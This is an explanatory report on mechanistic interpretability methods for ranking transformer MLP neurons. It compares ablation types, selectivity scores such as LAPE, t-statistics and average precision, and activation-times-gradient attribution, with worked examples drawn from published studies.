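# Finding the neurons that matter in transformer models: attribution scores and selectivity scores

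## Neurons in a transformer and what it means for one to matter

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers studying how these models work often look for the few neurons that matter for a given ability, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They rank neurons mainly by two kinds of score. Selectivity scores measure how much a neuron's activation (the number it outputs) changes between kinds of input, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. Attribution scores combine the activation with an estimate of its effect on the model's output. The two kinds of score can rank the same neuron differently because of how neurons are structured.

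### Inside the MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

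The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. In the older design, neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights, $w_{\text{in},i}$, and takes its dot product with the normalised residual stream $x$. The result is large when the stream points in roughly the direction of the weights, so the neuron works as a detector for that direction. A nonlinear function $\phi$ then reshapes the number. The simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. What comes out is the activation $a_i$. The neuron multiplies its output weights, $w_{\text{out},i}$, by this number and adds the product to the stream. Leaving out constant terms:

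$$a_i = \phi(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) based a popular interpretation on this sum, in which the input weights are keys that match patterns and the output weights are the values stored under them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same decomposition. With or without the memory metaphor, it makes sense to talk about one neuron's contribution to the sum because a researcher can change a single term and leave the others in that layer alone.

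Most current models add a gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the version that Llama and OLMo use, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has a third weight vector:

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to zero for very negative inputs, slightly below zero for mildly negative ones, and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Google's Gemma models use a near-identical function, GeGLU. Suppose the gate product is 4 and the input product is −3. Swish(4) is about 3.9, so the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts a large multiple of its output vector from the stream.

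Strong activations in a gated model can therefore be positive or negative. The sign is also partly arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of the activation without changing the neuron's contribution. A score that counts only high positive activations as "firing" will miss part of what such a neuron does.

### What makes it fire, and what firing does

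This design doesn't tie what activates a neuron to what the activation does. The gate and input weights, together with everything earlier in the model, determine the activation, while the output weights and everything later determine its effect. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate descriptions of a component and think a good account should include both.

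In 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of what they had detected, while those in later layers tended more towards removing it. So if two neurons both fire when the stream points towards *review* as the next word, one may strengthen that guess and the other weaken it, even though their activations look alike on every input.

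A neuron might also respond strongly to plural subjects but write in a direction that doesn't affect the verb. Or a later layer might cancel its contribution, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason not to infer importance from large activations. Conversely, a neuron that activates equally on plural and singular subjects doesn't distinguish between them, but the model may be unable to produce a sensible verb without it.

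### Importance by intervention

To find out whether a neuron matters for the output, one has to change it and see what happens to the output. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) consider a unit important if perturbing it changes the relevant behaviour. For example, if a model can no longer recall a country's capital after a researcher sets a neuron to zero, that neuron played a part in recalling capitals.

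In symbols, let $F$ be an output quantity, such as the logit of the correct answer. The researcher runs the model once normally, then again with the neuron's activation forced to a replacement value $\tilde a$ while later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. The effect is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(a \leftarrow \tilde a)) - F$$

where "do" marks a forced value. A neuron is causally important for a behaviour when this difference is large on the inputs that elicit the behaviour. Importance in this sense is always relative to an output quantity, a set of inputs and a replacement value, and two studies that differ in any of these can reach different verdicts on the same neuron without either having made a mistake.

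The procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate run of the model for each neuron. Llama-3.1-8B, a common research model, has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. The gradient of $F$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $F$ changes when the activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for every neuron. If the gradient is 0.02 and the activation is 5, reducing the activation to zero should lower $F$ by about 0.1. This estimate assumes that the rate stays constant between 5 and 0, which it may not. Attribution scores use this kind of approximation.

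### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablation means replacing an activation to see what changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the neuron's value on one other input, usually a near copy of the original with a different correct answer. Hanna and colleagues give the example of *The keys on the cabinet*, which should be followed by *are*, and *The key on the cabinet*, which should be followed by *is*.

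*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a neuron's activation is 10 on every sentence, zeroing it changes the activation by 10 and may badly damage the prediction, but replacing it with its mean, or with its value on the singular sentence, changes nothing. Zero ablation can therefore mark a neuron as vital to agreement when the other two methods would mark it as irrelevant.

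Both answers can be valid, because each ablation method measures a different kind of dependence. Zero ablation measures how much the model depends on the neuron having any output. Mean ablation measures dependence on whatever varies across the reference inputs, and, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, it preserves constant background work such as generic grammar processing. Counterfactual ablation is narrower still. Sharkey and colleagues describe swapping activations between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy, which can reveal the components that distinguish Paris from Rome but not those that establish that the answer is a city. Counterfactual ablation is usually the better choice for studying grammatical number specifically. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests a further option, a constant tuned to keep the model's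 loss as low as possible, so that as little of the damage as possible comes from a badly chosen constant rather than from the missing information.

Zeroing a neuron may also give later layers input unlike any they received in training. Activations are seldom exactly zero in normal operation, as Hanna and colleagues note, and later layers learned their weights with each neuron's usual contribution present. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can therefore disrupt later components that are relevant. When performance falls, the experimenter cannot tell whether the model lacked information it needed or failed because the input was unfamiliar.

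The practical importance of choosing between zero and mean ablation is less clear than the argument suggests. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the attention-output dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to about 50% with mean values and 48% with zeros. Most of those dimensions have values clustered around zero, so the two methods made nearly the same change. For MLP neurons, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the accuracy drops from zeroing groups of neurons correlated at 0.80 to 0.98 with the drops from mean ablation. This suggests that the methods largely agree on groups of neurons, at least for the six tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters tested, but they could still disagree on individual neurons.

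Taking replacement values from a real run is not a safeguard by itself either. When Pochinkov and colleagues used values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, Mistral's accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%, far lower than when they used zeros. Counterfactual ablation is justified only if the second input closely matches the first.

Some researchers ablate weights instead of activations, and then it may make little difference whether they use zero or the mean. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with their overall mean had nearly the same effect as zeroing them, because that mean is very close to zero.

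### Necessary and sufficient

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the other neurons are removed. Removing the set tests only whether it is necessary.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran both tests on a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons are spread over six layers and promote words that begin with a vowel after the article *an*. The researchers measured changes in the model's prediction with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On 8,000 prompts ending in *an*, zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the normal prediction, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect.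 To test sufficiency, the researchers kept the six and zeroed nearly all the other neurons in the same six MLP layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. The prediction barely changed, with a median divergence of 0.053.

To get that result, the researchers also kept four "always-on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on a large share of prompts whatever the content, and left attention and the other 26 MLP layers untouched. The six neurons are therefore sufficient for the contribution of six layers, while the rest of the model still processes the sentence. The second test would be meaningless if those six layers contributed nothing, because any neurons would then pass. Shilov and colleagues therefore checked that zeroing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons spoils the prediction, and found that it does, with a median divergence of 3.15.

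Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage to the prediction, and only removing several together disrupts it. Each neuron would therefore look dispensable if tested alone. This is expected whenever several neurons do the same job, so a failed necessity test is weak evidence that a neuron plays no part.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports a case where even a selected group of units looks dispensable. The study trained a classifier on the internal values of BERT, an older language model, to tell machine-written text from human text. Mean-ablating the selected units lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than ablating random ones, because thousands of other units carried overlapping information. Yet the selected units could still drive the classifier's output. Inserting donor values into them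 flipped its label for human text 10 to 16 times as often as inserting donor values into random units. The experiment measures the classifier's reliance on BERT's units, which need not match BERT's own reliance on them.

Necessity tests also need a control, since removing any large set of neurons reduces a model's capacity. Li and Subramani subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and composition. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of random neurons was disabled in each layer. The number of neurons disabled cannot alone explain so large a gap. Still, a changed part of speech is not necessarily an error, and the two sets were not matched by the size of their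 activations, which could account for some of the difference.

One could look for important groups of neurons by ablating every combination, but Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note that this is computationally intractable. Researchers usually score neurons one at a time instead, rank them and treat the top-ranked neurons as the group.

### Other things that go by the name

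Comparing such lists across studies is hard because researchers define "neuron" differently. In this report, it means an MLP hidden unit unless otherwise stated, as it does for Shilov and colleagues and for Li and Subramani. Sajjad and colleagues use the word for any single dimension of any component's output, so they count 768 neurons in one block of BERT's base version and 64 in one attention head.

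Those 768 are coordinates of the residual stream, and every MLP neuron can write to all of them. Ablating one coordinate removes a small part of what many neurons contributed, so the result is weak evidence about any one neuron in the narrower sense. The 9,216 units in the BERT study are probably also residual stream coordinates, since 12 blocks of 768 make exactly that number. Pochinkov and colleagues instead use "neuron" for a dimension inside an attention head, which has no activation function of its own.

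Weight matrices make the term "neuron" ambiguous in another way. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of "critical neurons" makes a language model collapse suddenly, and that most of them are in the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that holds the output weights. One dimension of this matrix corresponds to MLP neurons, so masking along it silences one hidden unit. The other corresponds to coordinates of the residual stream, so masking along it stops a whole MLP layer from writing to one coordinate. A finding that ten "neurons" can cripple a model therefore means rather different things in the two cases, and figures such as "1% of neurons" are not directly comparable between studies either.

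### What a ranking is for

One use of ranking neurons is to explain a model's behaviour. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have often preferred to work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. If this holds more widely, a good ranking would let researchers explain a model's behaviour without training a second network.

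Editing a model relies more on the highest-ranked neurons being the right ones. Zhang and colleagues describe work that identifies the neurons most responsible for processing a prompt's context and reweights them so that the model follows the context when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the highest-ranked neurons only respond to context, amplifying them may have no effect.

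Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster, so the lowest-ranked neurons matter most, and redundancy can make their ranks misleading. A ranking by individual ablation would put all six of the *an* neurons near the bottom, and an engineer who trusted the ranking could delete the whole group.

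## Selectivity: measuring what changes a neuron's activation

To compute a selectivity score, the researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, such as sentences with plural and singular subjects, records each neuron's activations and compares them between labels. The model's prediction plays no part in the calculation. In the attribution score that Shilov and colleagues use to find candidate neurons, by contrast, the activation is only one of two factors:

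$$\left|\, a \times \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a} \,\right|$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. The second factor is the gradient, which depends on the neuron's output weights, whereas selectivity scores have no gradient factor.

A neuron's selectivity therefore doesn't depend on its output weights. Setting those weights to zero would stop the neuron from affecting the rest of the model, but its selectivity score would stay the same.

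The approach comes from neuroscience. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the search for the stimulus that makes a cell respond most as neuroscience's canonical method for studying single neurons. Silencing one cell in a living brain is hard, so neuroscientists had good reason to rely on recordings. Ablation is easy in a transformer, but selectivity scores are still attractive because they need no backward pass and no separate run for each neuron. They also work for properties that no single output token expresses, such as the language or topic of a text.

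A neuron has one activation per token, so the researcher must first reduce these to one number per input. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) uses the highest value in the sentence. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the value at the final token, before the nonlinearity. Only the first method would detect a neuron that fires on a plural noun but is silent by the end of the sentence. However, the maximum tends to rise with sentence length, because a longer sentence has more tokens that could produce a high value. The two sets of sentences being compared should therefore be about equally long.

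### Comparing averages

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on one set of inputs and its mean on the other, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. If the mean is 3 on plural subjects and 1 on singular ones, the score is 2. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, extend this to any number of labels in a method called Probeless, which adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of label means $q(z)$:

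$$r = \sum_{z,z'} \left| q(z) - q(z') \right|$$

They use it to rank units for grammatical attributes such as number and tense.

With many labels, this sum favours neurons that split the labels evenly. With ten labels, for example, a neuron whose mean is 1 for one label and 0 for the other nine has 9 pairs that differ, while a neuron whose mean is 1 for five labels and 0 for the other five has 25. A search for neurons specific to one concept should therefore compare that concept with all the others together, as *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) does. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that keeps the sign of the difference, so neurons that are less active on the concept rank last. In gated models the sign of an activation is partly arbitrary, so the absolute value is safer.

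A raw difference also depends on the neuron's scale. Multiplying a gated neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ by ten and dividing its $w_{\text{out}}$ by ten leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the score ten times as large. Fan and colleagues' MeanSelect removes this dependence by dividing by the range of the neuron's activations on the concept:

$$\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

If the activations on plural subjects run from −1 to 9, dividing the difference of 2 by the range of 10 gives 0.2. A single extreme activation can make the score misleadingly low by widening the range.

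The t-statistic divides by the uncertainty of the difference instead, which depends on the standard deviations $s$ and the numbers of inputs $n$:

$$t = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

This is the usual score for a localizer, a method for picking the units that respond more to one condition than to a control. For example, neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords, and researchers can give a language model the same two kinds of text. If the activations have means of 3 and 1 on the two sets, with a standard deviation of 2 and 100 inputs in each set, $t$ is about 7.1.

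With 10,000 inputs per set, the same neuron would have a $t$ of about 71. A large $t$ shows that a difference is unlikely to be noise, but the difference may still be small. The number of inputs doesn't alter the ranking as long as all neurons are measured on the same ones, but it does affect which neurons pass a significance threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 23,000 neurons would pass a 5% threshold even if none responded to the property.

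Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted another measure from neuroscience, the class selectivity index, to study image classifiers:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The first term is the mean activation on the class that activates the unit most, and the second is the mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. For example, means of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5.

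That 0-to-1 scale holds because the networks in the study used ReLU, so no activation was negative. In a gated transformer, activations can be negative, so means of 1 and −0.9 would give an index of 19, and means of 0.5 and −0.5 would make the denominator zero. To use the index there, researchers have to replace the activations with non-negative values, such as absolute values or firing rates.

Morcos and colleagues point out that, even with ReLU, a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low index. This limitation mattered when they compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a technique that standardises activations during training. Batch normalisation lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class labels. Someone using only the index would have concluded that individual units had become less informative.

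### Ranking inputs and counting firings

Suau and colleagues measure how well each unit detects a concept. They rank the sentences by the unit's activation, from highest to lowest. At each sentence that contains the concept, they compute the precision, which is the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain the concept. The average precision is the mean of these values. For example, if the first, second and fourth of five ranked sentences contain the concept, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92.

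They call a unit that scores high enough an expert unit. In RoBERTa-large, with a threshold of 0.95, the median concept had seven expert units among the 221,184 attention and MLP units they examined. *Psychological Concept Neurons* applies the same score only to MLP units.

For a given set of inputs, average precision depends only on how the neuron's activations rank them, so rescaling the activations doesn't change the score. But only high activations count as detection, so a neuron whose activation reliably drops when the concept appears will score badly. The score also depends on how many of the inputs contain the concept. A random ordering scores about 0.5 when half the sentences contain it and about 0.1 when a tenth do, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance in the first dataset but well above chance in the second.

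Fan and colleagues also describe intersection over union, which uses a firing threshold. If a concept covers 100 tokens and a neuron exceeds the threshold on 80 tokens, 40 of which belong to the concept, the score is 40/140, or about 0.29.

For contrasts between languages, the standard score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They count a neuron as active on a token if its activation is above zero, or, in a gated model, if the output of its gate is. For each language $k$ they compute the share of tokens on which the neuron is active, $p^k$, then rescale these shares to add up to 1 and take the entropy:

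$$\tilde p^{\,k} = \frac{p^k}{\sum_j p^j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde p^{\,k} \log \tilde p^{\,k}$$

Low entropy means the neuron fires mostly in a few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages. The rescaled shares are 0.83 for French and 0.028 for each of the others. The entropy is 1.08 bits, compared with 2.81 for a neuron that fires equally often in all seven.

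The rescaling can give the best possible score to neurons that hardly ever fire. A neuron active on one French token in 10,000 and on nothing else has an entropy of zero. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for requiring a minimum level of activity. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and require each neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of a language's tokens to meet this requirement. About 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons qualified.

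The same calculation works for any set of categories. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages, and *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to cultures.

"Language-specific" is a slightly misleading name for the result, because a neuron shared by two languages can also have low entropy. If it fires equally often in those two and never in the other five, its entropy is 1 bit, lower than that of the French neuron above. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE counts such shared neurons as specific to each of their languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter margin score, which takes a neuron's firing rate for the emotion where it fires most often and subtracts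 its rate for the runner-up. A neuron with rates of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05 for three emotions scores only 0.05, although it clearly separates the first two from the third.

Information gain, also called mutual information, makes the weakest assumptions about how the activation relates to the label $Y$. It measures how much knowing the activation $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

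where $H$ is entropy. Take 100 plural and 100 singular sentences, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and a neuron that fires on 80 of the plural ones and 20 of the singular ones. Whether or not it fires, one label now has a probability of 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The gain is 0.28 bits. To use the activation's actual value, researchers usually divide its range into bins. With many bins and few inputs, even an irrelevant neuron will appear to carry some information, because chance alone makes the labels uneven within bins.

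### Three neurons on which the scores disagree

These scores mostly agree on a neuron that is high for the concept and near zero otherwise, but disagree on less obvious ones. For example, three neurons might respond differently to 100 inputs with a concept and 100 without it. The first rarely fires, with an activation of 5 on ten of the concept inputs and 0 on all other inputs. The second is always high but slightly higher for the concept, with activations split equally between 10.2 and 10.4 on concept inputs and between 9.9 and 10.1 on the others. The third stays within 0.1 of 5 on concept inputs, while on the others it is at 2 half the time and 8 the other half.

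| Score | Rare | Shifted | Middle-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| MeanSelect | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| t-statistic | 3.3 | 21 | 0 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Entropy of firing rates, in bits (low = selective) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average precision (chance about 0.5) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The rare neuron has a perfect index and perfect entropy because it fires only when the concept is present. Its other scores are low because it misses 90% of cases. Tang and colleagues' activity threshold would discard it. Often the label is too broad for such a neuron. If a "plural" neuron fires only on *children* and *people*, it may instead be an excellent detector of words for groups of humans.

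The shifted neuron separates the two sets perfectly, yet its index is close to zero and its entropy is as high as possible. Such neurons exist in real models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that LAPE misses because they are positive in every language, though at different levels, and others whose distinctive values are all negative, so that LAPE counts them as inactive. The study compares the whole distribution of activations in each pair of languages, using the area that the two distributions share:

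$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right) dv$$

This overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into two groups whose activation distributions overlap as little as possible, then keeps the neurons with the least overlap. The shifted and middle-range neurons in the table both have an overlap of 0, and the rare one has 0.9. In the study, other measures that compare the shapes of distributions selected nearly the same neurons, but measures that depend on the scale of the activations gave different results.

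Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that the model needs fewer because English dominates its training data. The newer study offers a different explanation, which is that LAPE cannot detect English neurons in the negative range. It found such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and altering the English neurons it selected harmed English predictions, while altering those selected by LAPE did not. The two studies used different models, so the older result may have more than one cause, but a low count from LAPE is not good evidence that a model has few neurons for a language.

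The middle-range neuron scores zero on every measure that compares means, and ranking the inputs by activation puts half of the negatives above the concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports units of roughly this kind. One unit in Llama-3.2-3B had middling values on articles about chips and computing. Articles near the top of that range mixed technology with business, and articles near the bottom mixed it with sport and world news. These units are coordinates of the hidden state rather than MLP neurons, and the articles were selected as illustrations.

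Information gain detects a middle-range neuron, but it may overstate how easily the model can use that neuron. A later component whose response rises with the neuron's contribution will respond more to 8 than to 5, so picking out the values near 5 takes a further nonlinear step. A model could learn such a step, but the selectivity score doesn't measure whether it has.

### Large activations and trained classifiers

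A neuron can be highly active without being selective, though the two are sometimes confused. A neuron with a mean activation of 50 on both singular and plural subjects is not selective for number. Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with a method that labels a neuron as specific to a language if it fires on more than 95% of that language's tokens. That method would label a neuron that fires on 96% of tokens in every language as specific to all of them.

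Haider and colleagues ranked units in GPT-2 by their highest activations and took the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%. The researchers interpreted this overlap as evidence that each unit encodes several concepts. A simpler explanation is that many units have large activations on any film review, favourable or not. Ranking by magnitude cannot distinguish the two explanations.

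Probing is harder to distinguish from selectivity because it uses the same data. The researcher trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from all the activations together, for example from a weighted sum $\sum_i \theta_i a_i$, and ranks neurons by the size of their weights $|\theta_i|$. Most probes include a penalty on large weights, and the choice of penalty changes the ranking. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty concentrates the weight on very few neurons, while an L2 penalty spreads it over groups of neurons that carry similar information. If two neurons have nearly identical activations, an L1 probe may give one a large weight and the other none, even though their selectivity scores would be almost the same.

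A neuron can have a large probe weight without any selectivity. Suppose neuron A adds a signal for number, +1 for plural and −1 for singular, to a much larger signal for topic, and neuron B carries only the topic signal. B alone can't help predict number, but subtracting B from A leaves only the number signal, so an ideal probe gives the two neurons weights of equal size. B's weight shows that a classifier can use B, but not whether any component of the model performs the same subtraction.

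Probes can also do well by learning the task themselves. Fan and colleagues trained probes to recognise parts of speech from 100 units of BERT. Accuracy was 95% to 98% with units chosen by various ranking methods, and still 92% with random units. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov tested two kinds of probe on 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of them, one kind of probe did better with randomly ordered units, or with the supposedly worst units, than the other kind did with the units it had ranked highest.

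To detect memorisation, researchers also train the probe on a control task in which each word has a random label. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task is also called "selectivity", but this measure describes the probe rather than how a neuron responds to a property.

Antverg and Belinkov object more generally that a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't use. They direct this objection at probes, but it applies equally to every score in the table above.

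### What a contrast cancels and what it leaves in

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of score. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of a constant $b$, a response $s$ to the property of interest, a response $c$ to something else in the input, and noise:

$$a = b + s\,y + c\,u + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent, and $u$ does the same for the other feature. The expected difference in means is

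$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = s + c\,(\bar u_1 - \bar u_0)$$

where $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_0$ are the shares of inputs in each set that have the other feature. The constant cancels, and so does any response to a feature that is equally common in both sets. If the feature occurs in 70% of the plural sentences and 20% of the singular ones, a neuron with $c = 4$ and no response to number at all will have a difference of 2, the same as the plural neuron in the first example.

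The choice of negative sentences can greatly affect the results, as in Suau and colleagues' data. For 1,344 concepts, the positive sentences contained a word in a particular sense, such as *note* meaning a reminder, and the negative sentences did not contain the word. For another 297, the negative sentences contained the same word with a different meaning, such as a musical note. In RoBERTa-large, nearly every concept of the first kind had a unit with an average precision above 0.90. Results for the second kind varied widely, and many of those concepts had no good detector. Many of the units found using the first kind of comparison could therefore be detecting a word rather than its meaning.

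Comparing a concept with everything else in a corpus can lead to the same mistake. Place names refer to places, but they are also capitalised proper nouns, so a neuron that fires on any capitalised word would get a high selectivity score for places. Using people's names as the control would rule out that explanation, because they are capitalised too.

Languages are particularly difficult to contrast because they often differ in script as well. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses LAPE to find its units, argues in its title that the models mostly encode script. Other results fit this. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons they identified were the same, which they attribute to shared characters. In the newer study of whole distributions, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with at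 least one other language, most often Japanese alone. A "Chinese neuron" may therefore be a neuron for Chinese characters. Serbian would allow a cleaner test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the script can change while the language stays the same.

Minimal pairs, such as *The keys on the cabinet* and *The key on the cabinet*, keep nearly everything else constant, and comparing within each pair also removes a lot of noise. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 10, and the plural version of each sentence is on average 1 higher than the singular version, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference. Over 100 pairs, an unpaired $t$-statistic is about 0.7, which is not significant, while the $t$-statistic for the differences within pairs is 10.

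Even here, a neuron might respond to the word form *keys* rather than to grammatical number. Irregular plurals such as *mice* help distinguish the two. Measuring the activation at *cabinet*, just before the verb, also helps, because there the model needs the number of an earlier noun to predict the right verb form.

Like counterfactual ablation, a close contrast misses neurons that contribute equally to both sentences. Finding all the neurons that contribute to choosing *are* would also require a looser comparison, for example with sentences in which no verb comes next.

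### Scoring on inputs not used for selection

Among several hundred thousand neurons, some will score highly by chance. If none of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B responded to a property and their scores varied independently, the highest $t$-statistic with 100 inputs per set would still be close to 5. On new inputs, the same neuron's expected score would be 0. Top-ranked neurons that do respond to the property are also likely to score lower on new inputs, because chance probably raised their first scores. Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for selecting units and measuring their response on the same data.

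The remedy is to choose the neurons on one set of inputs and report their selectivity on another. The two sets should differ in more than their sentences. Tokens from the same document share a topic and many words, so each document should go entirely into one set or the other. In a study of grammatical number, the second set should also use different nouns, or a neuron that responds only to the word *keys* will appear selective for plurals on both sets.

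*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* takes this precaution when testing interventions. The study selected neurons using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language, and evaluated them on separate Wikipedia text and on FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences translated into many languages. The FLORES+ test is more informative because it keeps the subject constant across languages. Wikipedia editions differ in the topics they cover, so a neuron that responds to a local subject could be mistaken for a language neuron on both sets of Wikipedia text.

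## Attribution: combining activation with effect on the output

Attribution scores estimate the effects of all the neurons at once by combining each neuron's activation with its gradient, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each neuron.

### Activation times gradient

Suppose one neuron's activation $a$ changes by an amount $\delta$ while the prompt stays the same. A Taylor expansion gives the change in the output quantity $F$:

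$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) = \delta\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a^2} + \dots$$

The linear estimate keeps only the first term, so it assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole change. Each kind of ablation corresponds to a different $\delta$. Zeroing the neuron means $\delta = -a$, so $F$ falls by about

$$a \times \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

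In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang and colleagues give this derivation as the reason for using activation times gradient as a score. It is positive if the neuron raises $F$ and negative if the neuron lowers it. Swapping in the activation $a'$ from the other half of a minimal pair means $\delta = a' - a$, and the estimate is then the attribution patching score:

$$(a' - a) \times \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

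Papers also use the name "input times gradient" for either formula, and some reverse the subtraction, which flips the sign.

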